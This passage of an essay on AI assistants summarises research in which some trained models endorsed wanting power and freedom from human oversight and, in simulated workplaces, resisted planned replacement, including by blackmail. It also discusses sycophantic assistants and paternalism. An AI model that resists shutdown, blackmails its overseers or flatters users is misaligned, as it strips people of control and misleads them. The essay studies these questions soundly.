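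In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three sets of principles to test the effects of training for virtue. The first drew on Aristotle's account of virtue and encouraged self-respect and the pursuit of excellence. The second drew on his account of natural slaves and taught obedience to human authority. The third was a general set of rules about being helpful and harmless.

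The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements, many about wanting power or freedom from human oversight. The virtuous models gave worrying answers most often, and the obedient models least often. The order reversed on requests for help with weapons, harassment and other crimes, where the obedient models were the least safe. Tests in simulated workplaces gave similar results.

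The paper's title is more alarming than its findings. Del Pinal and colleagues measured traits that would be dangerous in an extremely capable AI, not a wish to harm anyone. In one of the workplace tests, the AI learned that its organisation planned to replace or restrict it. The researchers counted both blackmail and asking for the decision to be reconsidered as resistance.

Still, one trait the study counts as risky is a willingness to stand one's ground, and an assistant needs some of that to tell the cook's student that her lease is bad after she has said three times that she loves the building. Developers would want it to stand its ground about the lease but give way when they try to switch it off, and these experiments don't show how to train an assistant to do both.

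### Comfort and paternalism

A woman who wants a kind word after a bad day may resent an assistant that withholds one for her own good. The objection is that she is an adult, and a company has no business trying to improve her character when she asked for sympathy.

The last study by Ibrahim and colleagues gives this objection some support. They had 500 people talk briefly to the flattering, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and choose which to go on talking to. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So they don't seem to have mistaken flattery for good advice. But they couldn't know after three exchanges how a month of it would affect them.

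Laukkonen and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by distinguishing guidance that people have agreed to from goals that others impose on them. People should be able to choose between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that helps with their long-term aims. But a student who tells her assistant in September to give her only hints may ask for the answers the night before a deadline. Brand's leprosy patients did much the same when they switched off their electric shocks. It seems reasonable for the assistant to remind her of her earlier request, and perhaps to make her wait ten minutes, but not to refuse for ever.

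Ibrahim and colleagues think that offering a choice of styles won't be enough, because so many people choose flattery, and that developers will mostly have to change the models themselves. This is closer to what the objector fears. But a company has to give its assistant some manner. Declining to call a bad plan brilliant doesn't deprive a user of anything she is entitled to, and she can still ask for praise if she wants it.

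The case for withholding comfort is much weaker than the case for withholding agreement. If a widow who can't sleep writes to an assistant, it can be kind to her without telling her anything false, and none of these experiments suggests that kindness would harm her. She may be right to grieve, as Brady would say, but she will grieve whether or not anyone is kind to her. An assistant that withheld comfort to make her stronger would be relying on the idea that misery builds character, and the studies that followed people through bereavement and illness give that idea very little support.
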